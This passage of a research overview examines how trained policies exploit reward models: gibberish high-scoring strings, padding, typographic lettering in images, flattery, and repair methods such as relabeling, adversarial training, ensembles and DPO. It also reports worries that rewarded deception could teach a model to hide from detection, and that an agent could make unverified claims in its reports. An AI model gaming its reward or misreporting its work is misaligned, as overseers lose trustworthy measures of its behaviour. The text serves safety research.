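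Kwa and colleagues also used the reward model's gradients to search for high-scoring strings of up to 133 tokens. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's own responses, and its log-probability under the chatbot was −1,340. Producing it in 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Choosing the chatbot's better ordinary responses would raise the reward far more for the same divergence. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find worse cases. TOMPA scored 26 above good answers on a later reward model, which suggests they were right to be cautious, although scores from different reward models aren't directly comparable.

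Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, which Kwa and colleagues think happened because errors and quality are related in practice. In one case they describe, mediocre responses have noisy scores and all others have exact ones, so strong selection mostly picks mediocre responses whose errors raised their scores. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

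If a developer squashes every score into the range from 0 to 1, no exploit can gain more than one point, and the threshold at a β of 0.05 drops from 520 nats to at most 20. A billion samples would probably include an output about that unlikely by chance. But Kwa and colleagues note that squashing also hides real differences among very good outcomes.

### Training without the penalty

When β is zero, there is no threshold, and the objective no longer refers to the starting policy. Setting β to zero has become common in training for reasoning. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open recipe, drops the penalty, arguing that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists four other projects that did the same and two that kept the penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, calls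 removing the penalty common practice and says that it led to neither over-optimization nor instability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) recommends choosing the penalty's strength separately for each domain, with a weak penalty or none for mathematics.

The penalty often makes little difference to accuracy. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) tested a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on five sets of mathematics problems and found an average accuracy of 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) also found little effect on the final score but kept the penalty for stability.

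Other runs went badly without the penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing it easily led to collapse, and a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *APO* (2025), which trains models that handle both images and text, reports faster learning at first without the penalty, then a decline as the model lost earlier knowledge. In *Where to Look*, a β of 0.05 cut the success rate from 24.8% to 15.0%, and a looser β of 0.01 cut it to 9.4%. These runs lost ability or stability, but none of the papers describes a policy that learned high-scoring gibberish.

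Most of these runs also replaced the reward model with a rule that checks the answer, and *DAPO* gives reward hacking as its reason for doing so. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one gives no credit to TOMPA's strings. The runs therefore show that training without a penalty can avoid gibberish when the evaluator has few exploitable errors, but they are much weaker evidence that the penalty is unnecessary with a learned reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still justifies the penalty in RLHF by the risk that the policy will exploit the reward model's errors.

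Even a simple reward rule can be exploited by text close to ordinary output. The visual-spatial model sometimes left its reasoning section empty and still received the reward for correct formatting. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model padded some responses with extra pairs of empty tags. This output is odd, but a policy already trained to use those tags needs only a small change to produce it.

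### Longer runs and moving reference points

Drawing a thousand times as many samples from a fixed policy extends its reach by only ln(1,000), or about 7 nats. Training for more steps extends it much faster. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run ten times as long would produce about a hundred times the divergence.

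Some methods keep a penalty but change the reference policy it is measured from. Huang and colleagues recommend regularly replacing the frozen starting policy with the latest one, which prevents the collapse described above and speeds up learning. They cite ProRL and DeepSeek as examples of this. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) measures the divergence from whichever recent version of the policy generated the samples.

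Such a penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can go. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, every round multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β) again. After m rounds the policy is proportional to:

π₀(y) × exp(m × r(y)/β)

Ten rounds at a β of 0.05 have the same optimum as one round at 0.005. In the example with a gain of 26, the threshold rises from 520 nats to 5,200. A developer who measured only the divergence within each round would see the same modest figure every time.

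Developers can also make the policy explore more widely. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes a weaker penalty on tokens where the starting model was uncertain, so that the policy tries more alternatives there. On addition problems with more digits than the model had trained on, this worked better than the standard penalty. The same change would help a policy find exploits if the evaluator could be exploited at those points. Other options are to change the starting distribution, as Zhang and colleagues did with their scrambled vocabulary, or to tell the policy in the prompt to look for exploits, as EleutherAI did.

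Developers often choose the limit for reasons unrelated to reward hacking. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a report on a model for science and mathematics problems, says that its developers removed the KL penalty because the reference model did not fit in the memory of their two H100 chips. *Euston* (2026) describes training an eight-billion-parameter model with a β of 0.001 and notes that this leaves the policy substantial freedom to move. The reward was 0 or 1, so the threshold for a full point of gain would be 1,000 nats if the algorithm used the raw reward.

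A text policy is unlikely to end up writing gibberish because of where it starts, how many samples and training steps it gets, and how strongly the developer penalizes change. A later training run can alter all of these. By contrast, a robot's realizability limit is physical, so its arm cannot pass through a table however long training lasts and whatever settings the developer chooses.

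## Can the reward model be repaired as fast as it is exploited?

Developers can update a reward model while a policy trains against it. They have people compare the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model on the new comparisons and continue training the policy. If the policy has learned to pad its answers, the labelers will see the padding and can mark those answers down.

The comments on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* include a long exchange about whether such repairs can keep up. Adam Gleave, the FAR.AI founder who wrote the essay, had warned that a policy might exploit its reward model faster than people could correct it. A commenter he calls Ryan replied that ordinary RLHF copes well with a flawed reward model.

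### What Gleave and his critic claim

Ryan argues that a reward model only needs to capture people's preferences among the responses that the current policy writes, not among all possible strings. Each batch of fresh labels makes it safe to optimize a bit further, and the next batch covers whatever the policy writes after that. In his view, almost the only consequence of an exploitable reward model is that training needs more labels. He expected larger models to need fewer labels, and commercial pressure to solve much of the remaining problem.

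Gleave agreed with much of this. He thought the worst case with repeated relabeling was a policy that bounced from one exploit to the next, which would be "useless, but probably not that dangerous". But the number of labels needed could be a serious problem. A modest number will do if the reward model generalizes well from each correction, but the number may grow exponentially if people have to correct most exploits one by one. In that case, developers might as well have people score the policy directly instead of using a reward model.

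He also expected the problem to get worse for models that outperform people. RLHF mostly brings out abilities that a language model already has, which takes little training. Teaching a new ability would take many more steps, and people could not supply fresh labels fast enough to keep up. Ryan doubted that the extra training would be necessary, because predicting human writing very well may already require more ability than the writers had.

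### Four rounds of fresh labels

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated relabeling with a simulated gold reward in place of people. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the gold model picked the better response in each pair. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model on these choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. The models were small: the policy had 410 million parameters, most of the proxies had 70 million, and the gold model had 7 billion.

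In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances if the policy restarted from its original weights each round. The gap between the proxy and gold rewards narrowed with every round, but the gains leveled off after the third, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth.

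Much as Ryan would predict, each round's repair worked only near the responses that the labels covered. The proxy's scores resembled the gold model's there, but the two diverged when the policy moved further away.

Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, and using only the newest ones worked less well. The policy's starting weights in each round mattered even more. When Wolf and colleagues let the policy continue from its previous weights, it over-optimized in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth, although the reward model had improved. They attribute this to a loss of entropy: the policy's responses had become too uniform for further training to change much. Starting from a blend of older and newer weights helped on average but did not rescue the worst runs.

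Gleave had suggested a similar reset. Developers would train the policy, collect labels on what it wrote, roll it back to an earlier checkpoint and train it again with the corrected reward model. The policy would keep nothing it had learned from a mistaken reward. He guessed that this would need many more labels than ordinary RLHF. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, resetting the policy took the same number of labels per round as continuing to train it and produced better policies, though it discarded the previous round's training.

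So Ryan is right, at least in simulation, that fresh labels keep a reward model accurate enough near the policy. But Gleave's worry about speed also has some support, since a single round was long enough to ruin a policy before the next labels arrived. Shorter rounds would help, because Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so halving a round should cut the divergence to about a quarter. However, the simulated labels had no noise, whereas the InstructGPT labelers disagreed with one another more than a quarter of the time.

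### How many corrections does it take?

Something like Gleave's exponential appears in the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived for a fixed set of comparisons. In the most favorable case, the gain in gold reward is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)) for M comparisons. Solving for M gives the smallest number that would allow a given gain:

M = (exp(g² / 2) − 1) / 2, where g is the gain in units of σ

A gain of 4σ needs at least 1,500 comparisons, 5σ needs 134,000 and 6σ needs 33 million. But the formula assumes that all comparisons come from the starting policy. After a round of training, responses that were extremely rare may be common, and labelers can compare them directly. Relabeling therefore avoids much of the exponential growth in comparisons, just as a policy can reach an exploit 100 nats away in ten easy steps.

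The formula covers good responses that labelers haven't seen yet, not exploits that they have to correct. For exploits, the most discouraging evidence comes from Go. According to Gleave's essay, an adversary could learn to beat the ordinary version of KataGo with as little as 0.3% of the program's own training time. Against a version hardened by training on such attacks, it needed 6%, which is about 20 times as much but still a small share. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the core weakness persisted in the hardened program.

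A policy in RLHF is a weaker adversary, because it also has to write decent answers and is usually trained with a KL penalty. Adv-RM needed only two rounds and about 1,000 examples to stop its own attack on a reward model. One correction can evidently block many similar exploits, but nobody knows how many different kinds there are.

Ryan's expectation that scale will help is partly right. Gao and colleagues saw less over-optimization with larger proxies, and Wolf and colleagues got better results when they enlarged the proxy from 70 to 160 million parameters. But *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), a FAR.AI study of language models under deliberate attack, found that size helped little in models fine-tuned only on ordinary data, though it clearly helped in models also trained on attacks. Larger models therefore still need repair, but they may be easier to repair.

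### Training against several attacks

If each correction covers only similar exploits, developers could train the reward model on many kinds of attack before the policy finds any. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tried this on reward models and on two kinds of search-engine model that score how well a passage matches a query. All three turn text into a number, so the same attacks work on each.

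The researchers took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one good response and three bad ones. All their reward models had ranked the good response first on these prompts. An attack edited a bad response up to 512 times, keeping the most promising versions at each step, and succeeded if the result outscored the good response. Some attacks made simple edits, such as swapping letters or deleting words. Others used the reward model's gradients to choose new tokens, or a second language model to generate plausible replacement words. In a separate test, the researchers inserted an unrelated sentence into the good response and counted any rise in score as a success.

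To repair a reward model, Tamber and colleagues added a penalty to its training loss whenever an edited text scored higher than the original. The combined version covered simple edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, as well as small changes to the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. No version trained on plausible replacements from a second model. The table gives the success rate of each attack on a three-billion-parameter reward model:

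| Reward model's extra training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible replacements | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on one kind of edit gave some protection against others. But the attack that no version had trained on still succeeded 97% of the time against the combined model, although it needed an average of 83 edits instead of 49. Training almost eliminated the effect of inserted sentences on the combined model, but simple edits and gradient-guided swaps, which it had also trained on, still worked more than 60% of the time. The researchers allowed many edits because a lower limit makes reward models look safer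 than they are.

Training one of the search-engine models on simple edits fixed its weakness to them but slightly raised the success rate of inserted sentences, from 21.1% to 23.0%.

Tamber and colleagues then used the repaired reward models in RLHF, with Llama policies of three and eight billion parameters and a β of 0.01 or 0.02. At both sizes, policies trained against repaired reward models tended to have a lower KL divergence per token than those trained against the ordinary one, and stronger adversarial training lowered it further. The repair may have removed some undeserved high scores that would otherwise have drawn the policy away from its starting point. But a lower KL divergence could also mean that the repaired models were worse at telling good answers from very good ones, so it isn't proof of less reward hacking.

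The win rates suggest that the policies really were better. Google's Gemini 3 Flash compared the eight-billion-parameter policies' answers to about 1,800 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders:

| Repaired reward model | β | Repaired wins | Ties | Ordinary wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium strength | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Medium strength | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High strength | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
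| High strength | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

The advantage is about 4 to 7 percentage points, which is small but statistically significant. The high-strength reward model produced better policies than the ordinary one, even though it was slightly worse at predicting held-out comparisons. Accuracy on ordinary pairs therefore does not measure everything that matters in training. But the judge was also a language model, and the researchers did not count exploits in the policies' answers.

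This evidence and Adv-RM's support only the claim that repaired reward models resist the attacks they trained on and, to some extent, similar ones, and that they hold up better against policies trained for about as long as those in the experiments. Neither study tested them against a policy that starts from gibberish, as TOMPA's does, or one that trains for much longer than usual.

### Several reward models at once

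Developers can also train several reward models and use the average or the lowest of their scores. Suppose each of five models overrates 1% of the responses a policy might write. If their errors were independent, all five would overrate only one response in 10 billion (about 23 nats), which would be hard to find even with a billion samples. But if just one error in a hundred came from something all the models share, they would all overrate at least one response in 10,000, and training would easily find such responses.

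Reward models share errors. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly correlated with its mistakes. They suspected the members were too similar because all came from one language model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, and that reward models lack diversity when their base models were pretrained on the same data.

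*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used Gao and colleagues' gold-model design and also tested proxy reward models on data with a quarter of the labels wrong, to imitate human disagreement. Its ensembles worked best with a cautious rule for combining their scores, while simple averaging did little.

Wolf and colleagues obtained a similar result with repeated relabeling, where developers can reuse the reward models from earlier rounds. With the small proxies, averaging the reward models from all rounds was no better than using the latest one. With the larger proxies, using either the average or the lowest score improved results considerably, and by the fourth round both came close to a single reward model trained on all the comparisons. The single model takes less compute to use, since every model in an ensemble has to score each response.

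An ensemble would probably stop an attack like Adv-RM, which relies on disagreement between reward models. But it would not stop responses that every member overrates, and a policy trained against the ensemble is rewarded for finding them.

### Removing the reward model

Ryan also pointed to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. He thought Gleave's argument implied that DPO would solve the whole problem. Gleave suspected that reward hacking would only become implicit, and suggested repeating Gao and colleagues' experiment with DPO.

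The derivation shows why he might be right. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, rearranged to give the reward:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_chosen)/π₀(y_chosen)) − β log(π(y_rejected)/π₀(y_rejected)) )

The policy now acts as its own reward model. Training raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, without sampling from the policy or scoring responses with a separate reward model.

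But the loss contains only responses that appear in the data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses, A, B and C. One labeler prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. If A and B start out equally likely, the loss is lowest whenever they stay equally likely. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C achieve this, but so do 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. No one has compared C with anything, so it could be gibberish. In RLHF, a policy that drifted towards C would sample it, and the reward model could then give it a low score.

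Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences. DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected sequence and shifted substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

For their main experiment, they ran a test much like the one Gleave had suggested. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using the same three methods and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. With loose KL limits, models often performed best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), fit the win rates well, although these methods don't use reinforcement learning.

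The smallest model began to over-optimize almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. The implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons barely predicted how good a model's summaries were, so a developer could not use it to decide when to stop training.

DPO can also use fresh labels if developers keep collecting comparisons of the latest policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues note in their 2025 review that research on this approach has mostly measured how many labels it saves, so there is less evidence on whether it prevents over-optimization.

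### Is a fooled reward model dangerous?

Ryan thought a policy that exploits its reward model would simply be less useful. Such exploits don't require a clever policy, so they should appear early, and companies would want to fix them. OpenAI's record fits this only in part. The company withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but only after it had reached users and encouraged some of them to act on impulse. The goblins persisted through several models. Ryan might not count the flattery, because he distinguished reward models that mispredict people's judgments from people who reward the wrong thing. The thumbs-up clicks were largely a case of people rewarding the wrong thing.

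Gleave's deeper worry is what a policy learns from an undeserved reward. If training even briefly rewards harmful behavior such as deception, it may strengthen some part of the network that works against the developers' interests. Later corrections might remove that part, or they might train it to avoid detection. Gleave at first called harms of this kind his central concern, but in a later comment he said he could see this particular question going either way. Ryan saw no reason why occasional exploits would greatly affect how a policy generalizes.

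Wolf and colleagues' over-optimized policies failed to recover, which shows that the effects of a bad reward can outlast the reward. But those policies had become repetitive, and the researchers did not look for concealment. Gleave's essay describes a closer parallel, a 2017 experiment on image classifiers. Training the classifiers to resist small changes to an image made them look robust to the standard attacks, which follow the network's gradients, but examples made for a different network still fooled them easily. The classifiers had learned to pass the test without losing the weakness, although they have nothing resembling an intention to hide it.

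Every repair based on human labels also requires a person to recognize the exploit. Ryan and Gleave both accept this, but they disagree about methods in which AI systems help people judge work too complex for them. Ryan thinks relabeling will keep those systems accurate too. Gleave replies that no one can supply the right label in such cases. He suggests that an AI judge could learn to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar inputs and pass them on for closer examination. That should be easier than judging every input correctly, but the judge would have to detect adversarial examples, a problem he regards as far from solved.

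## Do image generators have the same freedom?

Developers also train image generators against reward models, and these generators have nearly the same freedom as a language model. The reward model receives the generated pixels directly, with no camera or printed object in between. But the generator itself produces a compressed description of the picture, which a second network, the decoder, turns into pixels. The generator can therefore only make pictures that the decoder can produce, and early in reward training it mostly makes pictures like those it made before.

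### What a decoder rules out

Many of the experiments used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. As *HERO* (2024) describes it, the model starts from random noise, removes the noise step by step to fit the prompt, and then decodes the result. For a 512 × 512 pixel picture, the denoising works on a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers in each cell. Researchers call these 16,384 numbers latents, and the decoder expands them into 786,432 color values.

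Here the decoder is the main part of T, the map from the policy's output to the evaluator's input, and the decoder's range is the reachable set. If each latent value is stored in 16 bits, the decoder can produce at most about 10⁷⁸⁹¹³ pictures. There are more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures of that size, so the decoder can produce only a tiny fraction of them. A language model, by contrast, can write every response up to its length limit.

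This realizability limit usually stays fixed during training. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained only the denoising network and left the decoder unchanged. The limit rules out most attacks like the one on the panda, because a decoder with one latent value for every 48 color values generally can't reproduce a separately chosen change to each color value.

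But the decoder doesn't rule out nonsense. When Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for pictures that make large JPEG files, it eventually produced noise with nothing recognizable in it. If a reward model overrated such noise, the decoder would not prevent the generator from learning to produce it.

Some generators, such as Janus-Pro, work more like a language model, in that they write a picture as a sequence of image tokens and then decode it. A softmax gives every sequence of image tokens a non-zero probability, just as it does for text. A diffusion model that adds normally distributed noise at each step has a similar property, since a normal distribution has a positive density everywhere.

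Image reward models usually shrink a picture before scoring it. Many build on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, and CLIP's standard versions take images of 224 × 224 pixels. Shrinking averages neighboring pixels, which blurs the finest patterns but preserves colors, coarse textures and large lettering.

### Learning from scores

Black and colleagues' method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), treats each denoising step as an action. The network reads the prompt and the current noisy latents and computes the mean of a normal distribution, from which software draws slightly cleaner latents. Only the finished picture earns a reward:

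∇ E[r(x₀, c)] = E[r(x₀, c) × Σ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)]

Here c is the prompt, xₜ is the state with t steps to go, and x₀ is the final result. The sum runs over all the steps, 50 in these experiments. As with text, the evaluator can be a neural network or an ordinary program, such as one that measures file size.

One of the evaluators was trained on 176,000 human ratings to predict how beautiful a picture is. The highest-rated pictures in its data were mostly artworks, and after DDPO training against this evaluator, a generator that had made natural-looking animal pictures made artistic drawings instead.

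Another evaluator used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. LLaVA described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write text resembling the number in the picture. In one sample, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles.

Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack. The lettering is easy to see, but the picture is still an adversarial example in the broad sense, because a careful person would count the turtles. As with a language model's claim to have checked a calculation, the reward goes to a written statement instead of the work. A camera might not have prevented this either, because a robot could hold up a sign.

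The sampling limit also applies to image generators. For some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", the original generator never succeeded. Black and colleagues think training on such a prompt alone would probably have failed. The generator improved on these prompts because it also trained on easier ones. An exploit could spread from one prompt to another in the same way.

In a separate test, Black and colleagues used no KL penalty and trained on four prompts with ImageReward, a model of human preferences. On one prompt, "four wolves in the park", a second evaluator's score began to fall within 25,000 scored pictures, which they considered neither severe nor unreasonably fast. But the project page for *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* reports that, on every objective, the generator eventually destroyed all meaningful content. For the beauty predictor, this loss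 of content suggests a flawed evaluator. For the objectives based on file size, it isn't reward hacking in the usual sense, since noise does make large files and nearly blank pictures make small ones.

Sometimes the generator doesn't have to learn the exploit. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes research on samplers that add too much randomness, which leaves noise in the finished pictures. This noise can appear from the first training step, and a reward model may mistake it for fine texture.

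### Following the reward model's gradient

A developer can also compute how the score would respond to a small change in each color value. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, pass this information back through the decoder and the denoising steps into the generator. Their method, DRaFT, uses the chain rule:

∂r/∂θ = ∂r/∂x × ∂x/∂z × ∂z/∂θ

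where x is the picture, z its latents, and θ the generator's parameters. The first factor contains 786,432 numbers for a 512 × 512 picture, whereas DDPO receives a single score. Text has no equally direct equivalent, because a token can't change by a small amount.

DRaFT uses the same kind of gradient as the panda attack, so it is much closer than DDPO to a classic adversarial attack. But DRaFT changes parameters that the generator uses for every picture, so it tends to find patterns that work across many prompts.

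Clark and colleagues showed this with an ordinary image classifier. They asked the generator for animals such as a mouse and rewarded it when the classifier labeled the picture a cat. The generator mostly kept the animal's shape and gave it cat-like textures. These changes are visible, unlike the changes to the panda.

DRaFT raised the beauty predictor's score more than 200 times as fast as DDPO, so the exploits that come with a high score also appear sooner. The pictures improved at first, then became nearly identical. Even randomly switching off 95% of the predictor's units during training did not prevent this.

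In another test, Clark and colleagues trained an image generator against HPSv2, a model of human preferences, and used a second preference model, PickScore, to detect over-optimization. They tried a KL penalty and early stopping, but scaling down the learned parameter changes after training worked best.

It is less clear whether following the gradient harms picture quality more for each point of score gained. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier hypothesis that it does. A fair test would compare picture quality at equal scores, using the same generator and reward model. Clark and colleagues' comparison with DDPO measured only how fast the score rose.

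There is some indirect evidence from Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*. They measured how far a small, carefully chosen change to a picture could lower its score:

sharpness = r(x) − min r(x + ε), over all changes ε smaller than ρ

While a version of DRaFT trained Stable Diffusion on HPSv2, higher sharpness correlated with lower scores from two other preference models, PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). This fits the idea that the generator was moving towards pictures whose scores depended on small, meaningless details. But sharpness and the scores both changed during training, so the correlations don't establish that sharpness caused the decline.

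Kim and Sim then trained generators on the lowest score near each picture, so a picture had to keep its high score under small changes. With one gradient method, AlignProp, ordinary training had lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, and the new training raised it to 21.53. HPSv2.1, the score being optimized, reached 32.02 with the new training, compared with 24.93 with ordinary training. Blocking exploits alone should not raise that score, so the change probably made the optimization work better in general.

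Their results also differ widely between gradient methods. On another set of prompts, a version of DRaFT raised HPSv2.1 by 1.6 points while PickScore fell slightly. ReFL, a different gradient method, raised HPSv2.1 by 7.1 points and also raised PickScore. Access to the gradient therefore doesn't by itself determine how much a generator exploits the reward model.

### Flaws that several reward models miss

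Hong and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from scores more systematically. They trained the one- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards. HPS measures human preference. Grounding DINO detects whether the requested objects are present. ORM is a vision-language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt. The fourth reward combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

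Each reward mostly improved the qualities it measured. HPS produced bright, oversaturated pictures that matched the prompt less well, and its measurements began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Grounding DINO and ORM produced simple scenes with centered objects, but the pictures were less beautiful and realistic. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO made training more stable, but the colors remained unnatural.

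All four rewards also left the same structural errors. The pictures included bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with visible errors for the same prompt. They then checked which picture each reward model scored higher, counting a tie as half correct:

| Reward model | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
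|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Metrics with similar accuracy can fail in different ways. Grounding DINO was right in 46 of the 59 pairs where it gave different scores, but it usually gave both pictures the same score, so training on it puts little pressure on the generator to fix a bent racket. MANIQA and Aesthetic Score preferred the flawed picture in about 60% of pairs, so training on either could make such errors more common.

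ArtifactReward, in the last row, is Hong and colleagues' own detector. They prompt a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with a question about whether a picture contains unrealistic errors, and the score is the probability of "no" relative to "yes". They used about 200 labeled pictures to search automatically for a better wording of the question, without retraining the model.

They then added the detector to each training reward. GPT-4o graded the realism of the resulting pictures on WISE, a benchmark that tests knowledge of the world:

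| Training reward | 1B model | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

The detector made the images more realistic in every case, but usually somewhat less beautiful. Adding it to a separate recipe that already combined four rewards also made the images more realistic, so adding more rewards of the usual kinds hadn't solved the problem.

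The evidence is mixed on whether the structural errors are a universal form of reward hacking, as Hong and colleagues describe them. All four rewards made the smaller model's pictures more realistic than before training. The larger model's pictures became less realistic with HPS or Grounding DINO alone, which looks more like real damage. ArtifactReward's scores didn't rise meaningfully during ordinary training, so the usual rewards at least failed to remove errors. In many cases the generator may have kept errors it already made instead of learning new ones to raise its score.

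### Five million votes

More human data doesn't remove the problem. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about five million votes from Arena, a website where people compare pictures from competing generators. They then used its scores to train FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, by reinforcement learning. The reward kept rising while picture quality leveled off and then fell. Even at its best point, the trained generator won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

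Adding rewards for following the prompt raised the win rate to 64.2%. Ban and colleagues then examined 205 of this generator's failures and found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested garbled text, such as strings of letters on a napkin. It also drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. The garbled text resembles the lettering above the turtles, but it may have a different cause, because the reward here came mainly from a preference model and checks that the image followed the prompt.

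The researchers built a detector for each exploit and used it as a veto. If a detector found its exploit in a picture, the picture lost any above-average credit from the preference model:

adjusted preference = z − v × max(z, 0)

where z is the normalized preference score and v is 1 if a detector objects and 0 otherwise. A picture gains nothing extra for passing the detectors. When Ban and colleagues instead gave a bonus for passing, the win rate was only 52.6%, compared with 63.5% for the veto. A bonus gives the generator another score to chase.

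The veto led to more wins for clean text but didn't improve the overall win rate, which had been 64.2% without it. Averaging the parameters of the generators trained with and without the veto gave a win rate of 66.0%. In blind votes on Arena, this combined generator scored 1,202, up from 1,133 for the original. The results come from a single random seed, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

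### Does the decoder matter in practice?

The exploits in these newer experiments are mostly things that image generators already make, such as lettering, bright colors and photorealistic scenes. In *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), training on HPSv3 also produced attractive, people-centered pictures that broke the prompt's constraints. The starting distribution can explain this, as it can for language models. The decoder might also contribute by ruling out stranger pictures that would score even higher.

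*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) helps separate the two explanations. Its reward model scores latents instead of decoded pixels, so the decoder doesn't limit what the reward model receives. PickScore stalled or fell as training went on, so the generator did over-optimize. But the two exploits the paper identifies look familiar. The generator sometimes added people the prompt hadn't mentioned, and it drifted towards an anime style when the prompt didn't ask for realism.

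This suggests that the starting distribution does more than the decoder to keep the exploits recognizable, although the paper didn't train the same generator against a matching reward model that scored pixels. Over a long run, though, the starting distribution is the weaker limit. Black and colleagues' generators eventually lost all meaningful content, although their decoder hadn't changed.

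## Do agents that run code have the same freedom?

An agent is a language model that issues commands to a computer, reads the results and issues more commands, sometimes for hours. The commands are text, so the agent can in principle write any command. But instead of the commands, the evaluator may read a report the agent wrote, the result of running the agent's program, or a measurement of something outside the computer. How freely the agent can choose the evaluator's input depends on which of these it is.

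Suppose an online shop asks an agent to write a faster routine for sorting products by price, and to deploy it on the shop's website. The shop could score the work in any of these ways:

| What the evaluator reads | What the agent can set freely | What the agent can't set directly |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | Every word, including claims about speed and testing | Nothing |
| The results of running the routine on test lists | The routine's code | The output of that code on each list, and the time it takes |
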